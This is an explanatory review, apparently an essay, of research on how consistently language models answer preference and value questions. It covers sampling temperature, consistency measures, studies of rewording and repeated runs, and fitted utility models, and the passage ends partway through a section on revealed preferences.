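# How consistently language models answer preference questions, and whether role-playing prompts steady them

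## Preference questions, role prompts and the ways to measure consistency

Preference questions ask a large language model about values, tastes, traits or choices, and have no correct answer. Researchers take many of them from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and use the replies to describe a model's personality or to let the model stand in for human survey respondents. Developers have started to collect such replies too. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in November 2025 to question every model before retiring it and to publish the answers (Hung, 2026, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*). Those answers are of little use if the model would have given different ones a minute later.

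Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) put both preference and reasoning questions to nine models in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, a benchmark of psychological tests. For one preference item, the model rates the statement "Is original, comes up with new ideas" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In one reasoning item, Cecilia puts a packet of saffron in a drawer and goes to answer the phone, and while she is away her daughter moves the packet to the cupboard. The model has to say where Cecilia will look for it. The correct answer is the drawer, because she did not see the move.

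Readers can work out the answer to the saffron question from the story, but the item about originality has no correct answer. A higher number is simply scored as more openness, one of the Big Five personality traits (the others are conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A self-description can still be inaccurate. A model may rate itself as highly original and write dull prose, but someone has to read the prose to find out. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tells each model in the instructions that "there are no correct or incorrect answers".

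The line between preference questions and questions with a correct answer is less sharp than these two items suggest. Li and colleagues also used a dilemma in which a driver has badly injured a deer and must either leave it on the road or kill it to end its pain. Both actions are unpleasant, but the benchmark scores one of them as closer to common sense. This gives a preference question an answer key, so "consistency" on it partly means agreeing with whoever wrote the key.

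### How a model arrives at one answer

Given some text, a model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a step known as sampling. When the instructions allow only a number from 1 to 5, most of the probability sits on five digits. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much the draw favours the likeliest digit. With $z_k$ as the score of digit $k$, its probability is

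$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model puts 60% on "4", 30% on "5" and 10% on "3". At *T* = 0.5 the same scores give roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at *T* = 2 roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent, but the model is the same and the tester learns nothing new about it.

At temperature 0, the software always chooses the most likely token, which reduces variation but doesn't fully eliminate it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services can still return different text for the same prompt. According to Real Python, a programming site, testers can't use this setting on Anthropic models released after Claude Opus 4.6, because the company's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for them.

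The usual remedy is to ask the same question many times and average the answers. Contreras asked 25 models every item 30 times at temperature 1.0. For the seven models that exposed their probabilities, he also computed the expected score directly by multiplying each number on the scale by its probability and adding the results (4.2 in the example above). The two methods' scores had an average correlation of .999, so thirty repeats seem to be enough to recover a model's typical answer to a fixed prompt. This doesn't show whether that answer is meaningful.

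### The default character and the role prompt

Language models are trained in two stages. In the first, as Anthropic explains in its documentation, a model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. This produces a base model, which is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant with a recognisable manner. This assistant is the model's default character, the one it plays when nobody has told it to play another. On one theory, it is one of many characters the model could play.

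A role prompt, or persona prompt, is text placed before a question that tells the model to answer as a given person, character or trait. The assigned tendency is the trait, value or pattern of choices that the prompt's writer wants to produce. Li and colleagues tried four kinds of role prompt. For extraversion, the shortest was "You are extraverted." A longer one listed six adjectives, such as talkative and energetic. The longest was a paragraph, written by GPT-4, about someone who thrives around other people, and a matching paragraph described an introvert in sentences with the same structure. Their ordinary questionnaire prompt also contained a role, since it began "You are a helpful assistant." Such experiments therefore often compare a strong role with a weak one that is close to the model's default character.

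### Five things called consistency

Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least five different properties, and a model can have one of them while lacking another.

The simplest measure of consistency is whether a model gives the same answer on repeated runs. The prompt stays fixed, so any variation comes from sampling or from the service that runs the model. Preference answers can look very consistent by this measure. In Contreras's data, scores correlated at .965 or higher from run to run. The test works on essays as well as numeric answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long responses to each question at temperature 0.9, inferred a ranking of values from each response, and correlated the rankings in pairs. The rankings were more consistent for everyday moral dilemmas than for questions about technology, crime or politics.

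Consistency across wordings and option orders is harder. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) give the example that a model should reply the same way to "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and to a version that opens with "In your view". In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reversed the order of "Yes" and "No", replaced them with "True" and "False", and negated the statement. A consistent model has to flip its answer when the statement is negated.

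Rewording also changes models' answers to questions that have a correct answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on the original and five paraphrases of each multiple-choice benchmark question, and found that they gave the same answer to all six versions for about 70% to 85% of questions. A preference answer that changes under paraphrase therefore does not prove that preferences are especially fragile. Some of the changes would have happened even without rewording, so a wording test also needs to repeat the question unchanged.

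Consistency can also be measured across different items about one trait. A questionnaire on neuroticism might include "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and a respondent with a settled level of the trait should agree with one and disagree with the other. Shu and colleagues separate this property from the previous one. They test consistency within a single item, whereas most personality research looks for agreement between items. Perfect agreement between items is the wrong target, though, because answers that look inconsistent may be answers to different questions. As Moore and colleagues note, a person may oppose euthanasia morally without wanting the law to forbid it.

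A model is consistent across question formats if it shows the same preference whether it is asked for a rating, a forced choice or a trade-off. Contreras's models were stable when questions were repeated, but not when the format changed. He measured the same behavioural tendencies with direct ratings and with short scenarios that offered four possible responses, and the two formats' rankings of the models were unrelated (an average correlation of −.067). Hung tested this problem directly by putting the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, to eight models in five formats, with five repeats each. The repeats let him separate the effect of changing the format from sampling noise. In the five models that gave enough usable answers, the rankings from different formats matched poorly.

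Changing the question format does not always change the results much. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios, once choosing among three ways of handling emotion and once rating each from 1 to 5. The links between a character's traits and its choices stayed largely the same. For instance, conscientious characters were less inclined to show genuine feeling in both formats. This does not contradict the result for 25 models in their default characters, because the study tested one model under strong role prompts and the stable result was a pattern across characters.

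Finally, different models may agree or disagree with one another. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) calculates, item by item, how much more models disagree under a neutral prompt than when they simulate a human. This is sensible to measure, but it doesn't show whether any one model is steady. If one model always answers 5 and another always answers 1, they disagree as much as the scale permits, but both are perfectly steady. Two models that pick numbers at random will both average about 3 and appear to agree. The summary by Li and colleagues reports that preference answers vary "across different models". For example, ChatGPT scored 5 on assertiveness and Mistral-7b scored 1, which shows only that the two models differ, not whether either is steady.

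### Spread, matching answers and the neutral reply

Two basic measures recur in this research. One is the spread, σ, the standard deviation of a set of scores. In the form that Li and colleagues use, for $N$ items with scores $s_j$ and mean $\bar{s}$, it is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(s_j-\bar{s})^2}$$

If the answers to four items about one trait are 5, 4, 2 and 5, their mean is 4. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 0, 4 and 1, which average 1.5, and the spread is the square root of that average, 1.22. Four answers of 3 have a spread of 0.

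The meaning of a spread in scores depends on what varied. Answers of 5, 4, 2 and 5 to four different items may describe someone who is outgoing in most respects and shy in one, but the same answers to one repeated item are noise. The ends of the scale also limit the spread. On a scale from 1 to 5, a mean of 3 allows a standard deviation of up to 2, but a mean of 4.8 allows at most 0.87, so scores have less room to differ as they move toward an extreme.

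Another measure is the match rate, the share of questions that get the same answer when asked in two versions. If 8 of 10 pairs of answers match, the rate is 0.8. Li and colleagues compare whether the answers to the two versions were *correct*, which requires an answer key, whereas Shu and colleagues compare the answers themselves. With two options, random answers match half the time. The match rate can't be converted into a spread, because a move from 4 to 5 and a move from 1 to 5 both count as one mismatch. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between two distributions of answers, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Moore and colleagues use a variant of it, which can detect a drop from 90% "yes" to 55% "yes" even though the model's most likely answer has not changed.

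A respondent that ignores the question can score well on all these measures. Shu and colleagues warn that a model that always says yes will score well when the options are swapped. Questionnaire designers guard against this with reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait, such as "I keep my cool" on a neuroticism scale. The scorer subtracts the answers to these items from 6. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, and five of them gave the same number for every item, including the reverse-keyed ones. The table compares a respondent with a firm trait (first row) with two that always give the same number, using four items, of which the last two are reverse-keyed.

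| Answers given | After reverse scoring | Mean | Spread across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

Reverse keying reveals a model that always answers 4, but not one that always answers 3, because the reversed score, 6 minus 3, is also 3. That model's scores have the same spread as those of a model with a firm trait. Meyer and colleagues estimate response bias from how far the average of the forward and reverse means lies from the midpoint. This method also misses the model that always answers 3, whose estimated bias is zero.

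This happens in Li and colleagues' results, where Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b both have a mean of 3.00 and a spread of 0.00 on extraversion and neuroticism. Those scores are possible only if both models chose "neither agree nor disagree" for every item. The benchmark paper cites the two models' low spreads as evidence of human-level stability, but it is more likely that the models declined to take a side.

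A model that is forced to choose between two options can still be indifferent between them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing two values in the abstract, and the models gave one of those answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A two-option format would have recorded a preference in every one of those cases. "Depends" can be a good answer to a moral question, so a high neutral rate is not a fault in itself, but a tester needs to know the rate before calling a model steady.

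A better check is to change the content and see whether the answer changes too, because a model that always gives the same answer would pass a paraphrase test but fail this one. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier models this way on medical cases. It repeated each case unchanged, then paraphrased the statements of values, and then reversed them, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B. The models rarely flipped their decisions after a paraphrase and did so far more often after a reversal.

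## Whether preference answers are less steady than reasoning answers

The claim that language models answer reasoning questions more steadily than preference questions comes from a 2024 benchmark by Li and colleagues. It tested nine models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT, two sizes of Llama 3 and three Mistral models, on thirteen sets of questions at temperature 0.5. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The claim may still hold, but the benchmark supports it less well than its summary suggests.

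### The evidence in the 2024 benchmark

The best result for steady reasoning comes from a story-memory task, which tests whether a model keeps track of what characters think about each other. In one story, Sam needs stamps for his grandmother's birthday card, and Helen sends him to a shop that has moved. The model then judges statements about who believed what. When Li and colleagues changed the characters' names and genders and asked again, all nine models had match rates above 0.9. The task has only 18 items, so a match rate above 0.9 means that at most one item per model switched between right and wrong.

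A high match rate doesn't require good reasoning. Mistral-7b judged 55.6% of the statements correctly, barely better than guessing, but it passed the consistency check along with the others.

Models were less consistent on the false-belief tasks, which include the saffron story. In another of these tasks, a bottle of beer is labeled "wine", and the model has to say what a character who has only seen the label will expect to find inside. When Li and colleagues swapped the label and the contents, GPT-4, GLM4, Llama3-70b and Mixtral-8x22b had perfect match rates, but Mistral-7b scored 0.65, Mixtral-8x7b 0.50 and Llama3-8b 0.45. When they instead reversed the order of the two options, Llama3-8b's rate fell to 0.30. Some models were therefore very inconsistent even on questions with a correct answer that any careful reader can find in the text.

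Li and colleagues used another measure for the tests of emotional understanding. They moved the correct option between positions A, B, C and D and calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy, which was below 0.1 for most models. But accuracy can stay the same while the answers change, for example if a model gets ten questions wrong that it previously got right and ten right that it previously got wrong.

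The most striking preference result is GPT-4's spread of 1.50 across the openness items, against 0.66 for people, but the two figures probably measure different things. The human figure comes from more than three million questionnaires and most likely describes how much people's average scores differ. Averaging each person's answers removes the variation between items that GPT-4's figure measures.

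Openness was also GPT-4's most extreme trait, since its spreads on the other four were between 0.83 and 0.87. Low spreads are not very reassuring either. ChatGPT, Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b had some of the lowest, and their mean scores on all five traits were between 2.88 and 3.56. On this measure, a model looks more stable the closer its answers stay to the middle of the scale, and Llama3-8b's all-3 answers are the extreme case.

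In the benchmark's results, models also differ widely on a questionnaire about culture. Its items are about people "in this society" (for example, whether they are generally assertive), but they don't name the society. Two models may disagree because they are answering about different countries, in which case their answers are not preferences.

Li and colleagues mostly measured reasoning answers by match rates, and preference answers by their spread across items or by differences between models. Neither preference measure shows whether a model would repeat its answers.

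One part of the benchmark does allow a direct comparison, because it uses the same question formats for clear and ambiguous cases. Li and colleagues gave the models two sets of moral dilemmas and asked about each dilemma in two forms, a choice between A and B and a yes-or-no question about whether the model prefers one action to the other. In the low-ambiguity set, one action is plainly bad, as when a surgeon can either follow the procedure or make a critical mistake. In the high-ambiguity set, which includes the injured deer, both actions are unpleasant. Match rates ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 on the first set and from 0.54 to 0.86 on the second, and every model did worse on the ambiguous dilemmas. GPT-4 dropped from 0.99 to 0.83, and Mistral-7b dropped from 0.98 to 0.54, which is about what random answers would give.

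Here the models, the measure and the change of wording are the same, so the drop is real, but its cause is less clear. The ambiguous dilemmas lack an answer that nearly everyone accepts, and their options are also closer in appeal. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of the questions.

### Repeated runs on mathematics and emoji

The benchmark's headline result did not come from repeating identical prompts, but a later experiment did repeat them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question five times at temperature 0.2. Both models were highly consistent on a mathematical reasoning task, but when the task was to choose the emoji that goes with a tweet, more than half of the questions did not get the same answer in all five runs.

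Choosing an emoji for someone else's tweet is an odd example of a preference question, so this is weaker evidence for the contrast than it looks. Each tweet is labelled with the emoji its writer used, and a model's prediction is right or wrong. Both tasks therefore have an answer key, and the experiment can't show what happens when there is none. It does show that models' answers vary more when several answers are plausible and the prompt gives little basis for choosing between them.

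The test is also strict, because a single deviation in five runs makes an item inconsistent. If a model picks its favourite emoji 87% of the time, the chance that it does so in all five runs is 0.87⁵, or about 50%. A model this steady on every item would still count as inconsistent on about half of them.

Zhang and colleagues make some use of the answer key, subtracting the share of runs that gave the correct answer from the share that gave the most common one. The difference was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3, so both models repeated themselves much more often than they were right. The researchers describe this as being confidently wrong. More relevant here, the models favoured certain emoji and returned to them, though not every time.

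### How close options produce changing answers

A model can change its answer often for a simple reason: two options have nearly equal scores. With two options, the formula for sampling reduces to a function of the gap between their scores. If $d$ is the first option's lead, the probability that the model picks it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

and the probability that two separate runs agree is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, because both runs can pick the first option or both can pick the second. At temperature 1, the lead $d$ is also the log-odds of the first option.

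Suppose that rewording the question reduces the first option's lead by one unit. The table shows the effect at temperature 1 for three invented leads.

| Lead of the first option | Probability of choosing it | Two runs agree | Probability after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 79% | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 51% | 0.33 |

With a lead of 4, the model nearly always gives the same answer, and the new wording hardly changes that. With a lead of 0.3, two runs agree only about half the time, and the same rewording reverses the usual answer. The calculation is the same whether the question is about ethics or arithmetic, so the model will answer a preference question more steadily than a factual one if it has a stronger lead on the preference question.

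At temperature 0.2, the lead of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.82, and two runs agree 70% of the time, so the answer looks reasonably settled. But the rewording lowers the probability to 0.03, and the model switches almost completely to the other answer. A low temperature can therefore hide a near-tie from a tester who only repeats the question, while making the effect of rewording larger.

Assuming that every rewording moves the lead by the same amount is a simplification. Some edits slightly change a question's meaning or hint at what the person asking wants to hear, and those could easily shift a lead of 4 too.

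### Is the missing answer to blame, or the closeness of the options?

Small models give inconsistent answers even to questions that have a correct answer, which suggests that the lack of one is not the only reason models waver on preference questions. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models multiple-choice general-knowledge questions ten times each, and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. At temperature 0.3, the base version of Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of the questions and the post-trained version on 79%. At temperature 1.0, these fell to 11% and 50%. Three larger models were consistent on 96% to 99% of the questions at their best temperatures.

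Models were less accurate on the questions they answered inconsistently. At temperature 0.3, the base Llama model was right on 81% of the questions it answered consistently, but on the others its most common answer was right only about 38% of the time. The near-tie account predicts this, because when a model can't identify the right answer, several options will tend to have similar scores.

Larger models can give steady answers that are wrong. Mixtral-8x7b gave consistent answers to 99% of the questions at temperature 0.3, and 29% of all its answers were consistently wrong. The same model scored only 0.50 on the reworded bottle stories. The comparison is loose because the questions are different, but it shows that repeating questions and rewording them can give very different results for the same model.

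Language models can also be inconsistent on reasoning puzzles. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve puzzles from research on human reasoning, including the Monty Hall problem, ten times each. The same model sometimes solved a puzzle and sometimes reasoned illogically about it. GPT-4 did best, reaching the correct answer by sound reasoning in 69.2% of its responses. The models wrote out their reasoning before or around the answer, which gives randomness more chances to affect the result, because one different word early on can lead to a different argument.

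These results show that models can be unsteady even on questions with an answer key. An earlier and larger study, from which Li and colleagues took their dilemmas, suggests that models can also be steady without one. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, put 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity dilemmas to 28 models. They asked about each dilemma in three ways, with the options in both orders, and sampled each of the six versions several times at temperature 1.

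Most models confidently chose the sensible action in the clear cases, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But seven models, including GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, often showed a clear preference in the ambiguous cases too. Their answers split roughly 80 to 20 on average. In one dilemma, on which people disagree deeply, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models all strongly favoured refusing.

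One result from Scherrer and colleagues fits the near-tie account less well. When they measured how much a model's distribution of answers changed between the six versions, most models were about equally consistent on the clear and the ambiguous dilemmas. If rewording moved the favored option's lead by the same amount in every dilemma, the distributions should have changed more on the ambiguous ones. The measure may be part of the explanation, because it counts a model that splits 50 to 50 under every wording as perfectly consistent, whereas a match rate would give the same model 0.5. Some of the weaker models were also sensitive to the order of the options, which can change answers to clear dilemmas too.

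Number sequences are a cleaner case of a question with more than one good answer. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) used sequences that several rules could have produced. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one permitted rule and with 15 under another. The researchers asked a model for the next number, separately asked it for the rule, and checked whether the two replies were consistent. At temperature 0, the replies were consistent 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and 82% of the time for GPT-4. If the models had chosen at random among valid answers, the expected rate would have been between 9% and 15%.

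The models thus tended to give the same valid answer when the task changed, and instructions to choose randomly made little difference. Even so, text-davinci-003 usually gave the other valid answers more probability than any wrong number. Bartsch and colleagues used temperature 0, at which a model always gives its most probable answer, even if the lead is narrow, so their figures are a best case. The experiment shows that a model can be fairly consistent when more than one answer is acceptable, although choosing the next number in a sequence is not a matter of values.

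#### Tests that vary how close the options are

Other studies compare preference questions only with each other, so none of the questions has an answer key. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) had eight models choose between competing values in five variants of each case. Depending on the model, the answer was the same across all five variants in 57% to 69% of cases. Choosing at random would produce that result in about 6% of cases. Consistency was highest for values that psychologists place far apart, such as pleasure and concern for all people, and lowest for values that the study treats as neighbours, such as security and concern for all people.

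That pattern fits the near-tie account, although two values can be very different in kind and still equally attractive to a model. The study also reports that every model gave at least three matching answers in every set of five. With only two options, any five answers must include at least three that match, so this result is not evidence of stable underlying preferences, as the study suggests it is.

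*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) looked at moral principles instead, testing five models on twelve sets of cases. In 36 of the 60 combinations, the model's answers fitted a choice model that yields a ranking of the principles. The same principles tended to appear near the top and bottom, while the rest moved around. Reversing the order of the options also changed some rankings. Close scores in the middle of a ranking would produce roughly this pattern, and people show similar order effects. Moore and colleagues likewise found that models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones.

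The most direct test is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault in 2,939 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models first judged the unedited posts repeatedly, to show how often each disagreed with itself, and then judged edited versions, to show how often the verdict flipped.

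If near-ties cause the flips, edits should overturn more verdicts in disputes where the model disagrees with itself. They did, and the correlation between self-disagreement and flips ranged from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. Flips were most common in disputes where the model had blamed nobody. Squaring the correlations suggests that self-disagreement accounts for a substantial part of the variation in flips, between 14% and 50%, with other causes accounting for the rest.

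The type of edit mattered too. Small changes, such as a different location or weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The models already disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of the unedited posts, so many of the flips from small changes would have happened anyway. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the narrator's perspective changes what a model infers about the people involved. In the calculation above, such a retelling has a larger effect than a change in the weather, so it can overturn a larger lead.

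Questions also differ in how many good answers they allow. *Which paper are you citing?* has one short answer, while *Why did the researchers choose this method?* can have dozens of good ones. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran DeepSeek eight times on 44 questions about a single scientific paper and measured how similar the replies were. The average similarity was 0.921 for factual questions and 0.551 for questions that asked for a justification. None of these questions was about the model's own preferences. Longer replies have more room to differ, so comparing a multiple-choice arithmetic question with an open question about values would exaggerate any effect of having no correct answer.

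### What repeated runs show on newer models

In several tests from 2026, recent models' preference answers changed very little when the question stayed the same. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model answered three times with its reasoning mode on and three times with it off or at its lowest setting. For each model and setting, the three yes-or-no verdicts differed on at most seven scenarios. The models also gave the same verdict to both versions in nine or ten of ten paraphrased pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

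The models' stated reasons were less steady than their verdicts. Madur also had the models name the ethical framework behind each judgment, such as utilitarianism, and this label varied in 4 to 22 scenarios. This may be because several moral theories often recommend the same action, so a model can change the label while keeping its verdict.

With reasoning off or minimal, the five models disagreed with one another on 21 of the scenarios, and their agreement on those was close to chance. But each model was mostly steady in its own verdicts. None varied on more than seven scenarios in total, so each must have repeated the same verdict on at least 14 of the 21 disputed ones.

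Models' ratings tend to vary more across repeated runs than their verdicts do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) repeated questions about moral responsibility in healthcare ten times for each of 19 model configurations. The most common rating appeared in a median of 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. Random answers would give about 20% on the five-point scales and 14% on the seven-point ones. The rating scale itself creates near-ties, because a model with a settled opinion may still have little reason to choose a 4 over a 5.

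Models from the same period also differ widely in steadiness. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer survey questions as people described in the prompt, ten times each at temperature 0.2, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored about 0.97, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60. These answers were given in a role, so they don't reveal much about the models' default characters, but they do show that a recent model can still be unsteady.

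The new results weaken the idea that preference answers are unsteady in general, but they don't show whether the same models are even steadier on questions with correct answers. Madur's scenarios, for example, have neither the answer key nor the matching set of factual questions that a fair comparison would need.

### Whether training rewards steadiness only where answers can be checked

Training could still plausibly make preference answers less steady than reasoning answers. Developers train models on mathematics and programming with automatic checks that reward only a correct final answer. Over many rounds, this should concentrate probability on the correct option. No such check exists for whether honesty matters more than kindness, so the preferred option's lead in probability might stay small on such questions. A direct test of this hypothesis would compare one model's answers to both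 kinds of question before and after such training, using preference and reasoning questions whose options were about equally close in probability before it.

The available comparisons cover only part of this question. Pinhanez and colleagues found that post-trained versions of small models were steadier than base versions on factual questions. For Granite 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM, the share of consistent answers at temperature 0.3 was 63% before post-training and 78% after. This difference shows the effect of post-training as a whole, which includes much more than training on checkable problems.

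Post-training may also make preference answers steadier. The seven models that stayed fairly certain on ambiguous dilemmas were mostly commercial, and Scherrer and colleagues hypothesize that training on human preferences gave several of them leanings that carried over to new cases. However, the models also differed in size and in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They compared base and instruction-trained versions of the same models on questions about values, and the trained versions' answers formed tighter clusters. Part of this evidence consists of two-dimensional maps of ten-dimensional data, which can distort how tight a cluster is.

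*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports training a model on moral arguments with no answer key, using rewards the model assigned to itself. Afterwards, the model held firmly to its verdicts when the order of presentation changed. So training can steady answers that nobody can check, and the word "only" in the hypothesis is too strong.

The model became steadier, but its judgment did not improve. When the two sides of the same conflict each told their story, the model sided with both narrators in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. As scored by a separate judge model, its acceptance of the user's framing of the problem rose by 4.3 percentage points. Putting four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt gave comparable steadiness without any training, and reduced the rate of siding with both narrators to 26.8%.

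## The view that models have stable preferences beneath the noise

A person who slightly prefers tea to coffee will sometimes order coffee, and one such order does not show that the preference has changed. One view holds that language models likewise have a settled order of preference, and that sampling, option order and small changes in wording add noise to their answers. Defenders of this view therefore give little weight to single answers. They collect thousands of choices and check whether one set of numbers, assigned to the options, can account for them.

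### How forced choices become fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out a procedure that several later studies borrow. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. Because option order can affect the answer, they presented each pair in both orders and sampled ten answers for each order. If a model chooses the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, its estimated probability of preferring the kayak is 0.8.

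The next step turns these probabilities into a number for each outcome, called its fitted utility. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that assumes an outcome's utility fluctuates from one choice to the next. Each time the language model compares A with B, A's utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and B's is a separate draw from its own distribution. The language model picks the outcome with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$, so the probability of choosing A is

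$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $x$.

Suppose A has a mean of 1.0, B has a mean of 0.5, and both standard deviations are 1. The fraction is 0.5 divided by 1.41, or about 0.35, which gives about a 64% probability of choosing A. Although the preference for A is fixed, the model chooses B 36% of the time, and two separate runs disagree 46% of the time. A single reversal therefore does not refute a stable preference. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses this simpler version, with every standard deviation set to 1, so only the means need fitting.

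Software finds the means and standard deviations by starting with provisional values, predicting the probability for every pair the model has answered, and adjusting the values until the predictions are close to the observed shares. Only relative values matter, since adding 10 to every mean would leave every prediction unchanged. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of them. They concentrated on pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

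They then tested the utilities on randomly chosen pairs that the fit had not used. A prediction is correct if the model usually chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) follows the same steps and, like the original study, looks for preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. No set of utilities can reproduce a cycle, because *x* would need a higher utility than itself.

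### Evidence that larger models are more coherent

GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its choices in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% when Mazeika and colleagues applied the same procedure to random answers. Across 23 models, accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge (correlation about 0.76). Cycles also became rarer, making up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random answers would produce cycles a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three pairs are cycles.

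A consistent order doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If the utilities measure how much a model values each outcome, this lottery's utility should equal the average of the utilities of its two results. The gap between the lottery's utility and the average shrank as models became more capable. They also repeated the main measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, and after long software-engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

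All this is good evidence that the models have some order of preference, but a coarse order could produce the same accuracy. Many random pairs are easy, because the outcomes range from receiving $500,000 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Suppose a model only sorted the outcomes into six equal groups, from best to worst, and chose at random between outcomes in the same group. Two random outcomes would share a group about one time in six, and half of the predictions for those pairs would be wrong, so the accuracy would still be about 92%.

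The cycle rate also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If three outcomes have means of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, and a model answers one question about each pair, its answers form a cycle about 20% of the time, even though the underlying order never changes. With means of 4, 2 and 0, cycles appear less than 1% of the time. A high cycle rate is therefore compatible with a stable order. Cycles may become rarer in larger models mainly because their preferences are stronger, which would still support the stable-preference view.

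Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models were more decisive. GPT-4o gave its favoured outcome an average of 90.3% of the answers, against 58.7% for the random baseline. (The baseline is above 50% because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.)

In the pairs where GPT-4o was not decisive, it often chose option A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured option B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie, though a critic could call it inconsistent because the model switches outcomes when the order changes. Averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50%, so the fit places their utilities close together. A 50% average alone could come from an indifferent model or from one that ignores the options, but GPT-4o's decisiveness on other pairs makes indifference the better explanation in its case.

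### Choices that models have to carry out

A model that chooses the kayak never receives one, so its choice has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had twenty models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose a task and then start doing it. They ran three forced-choice experiments:

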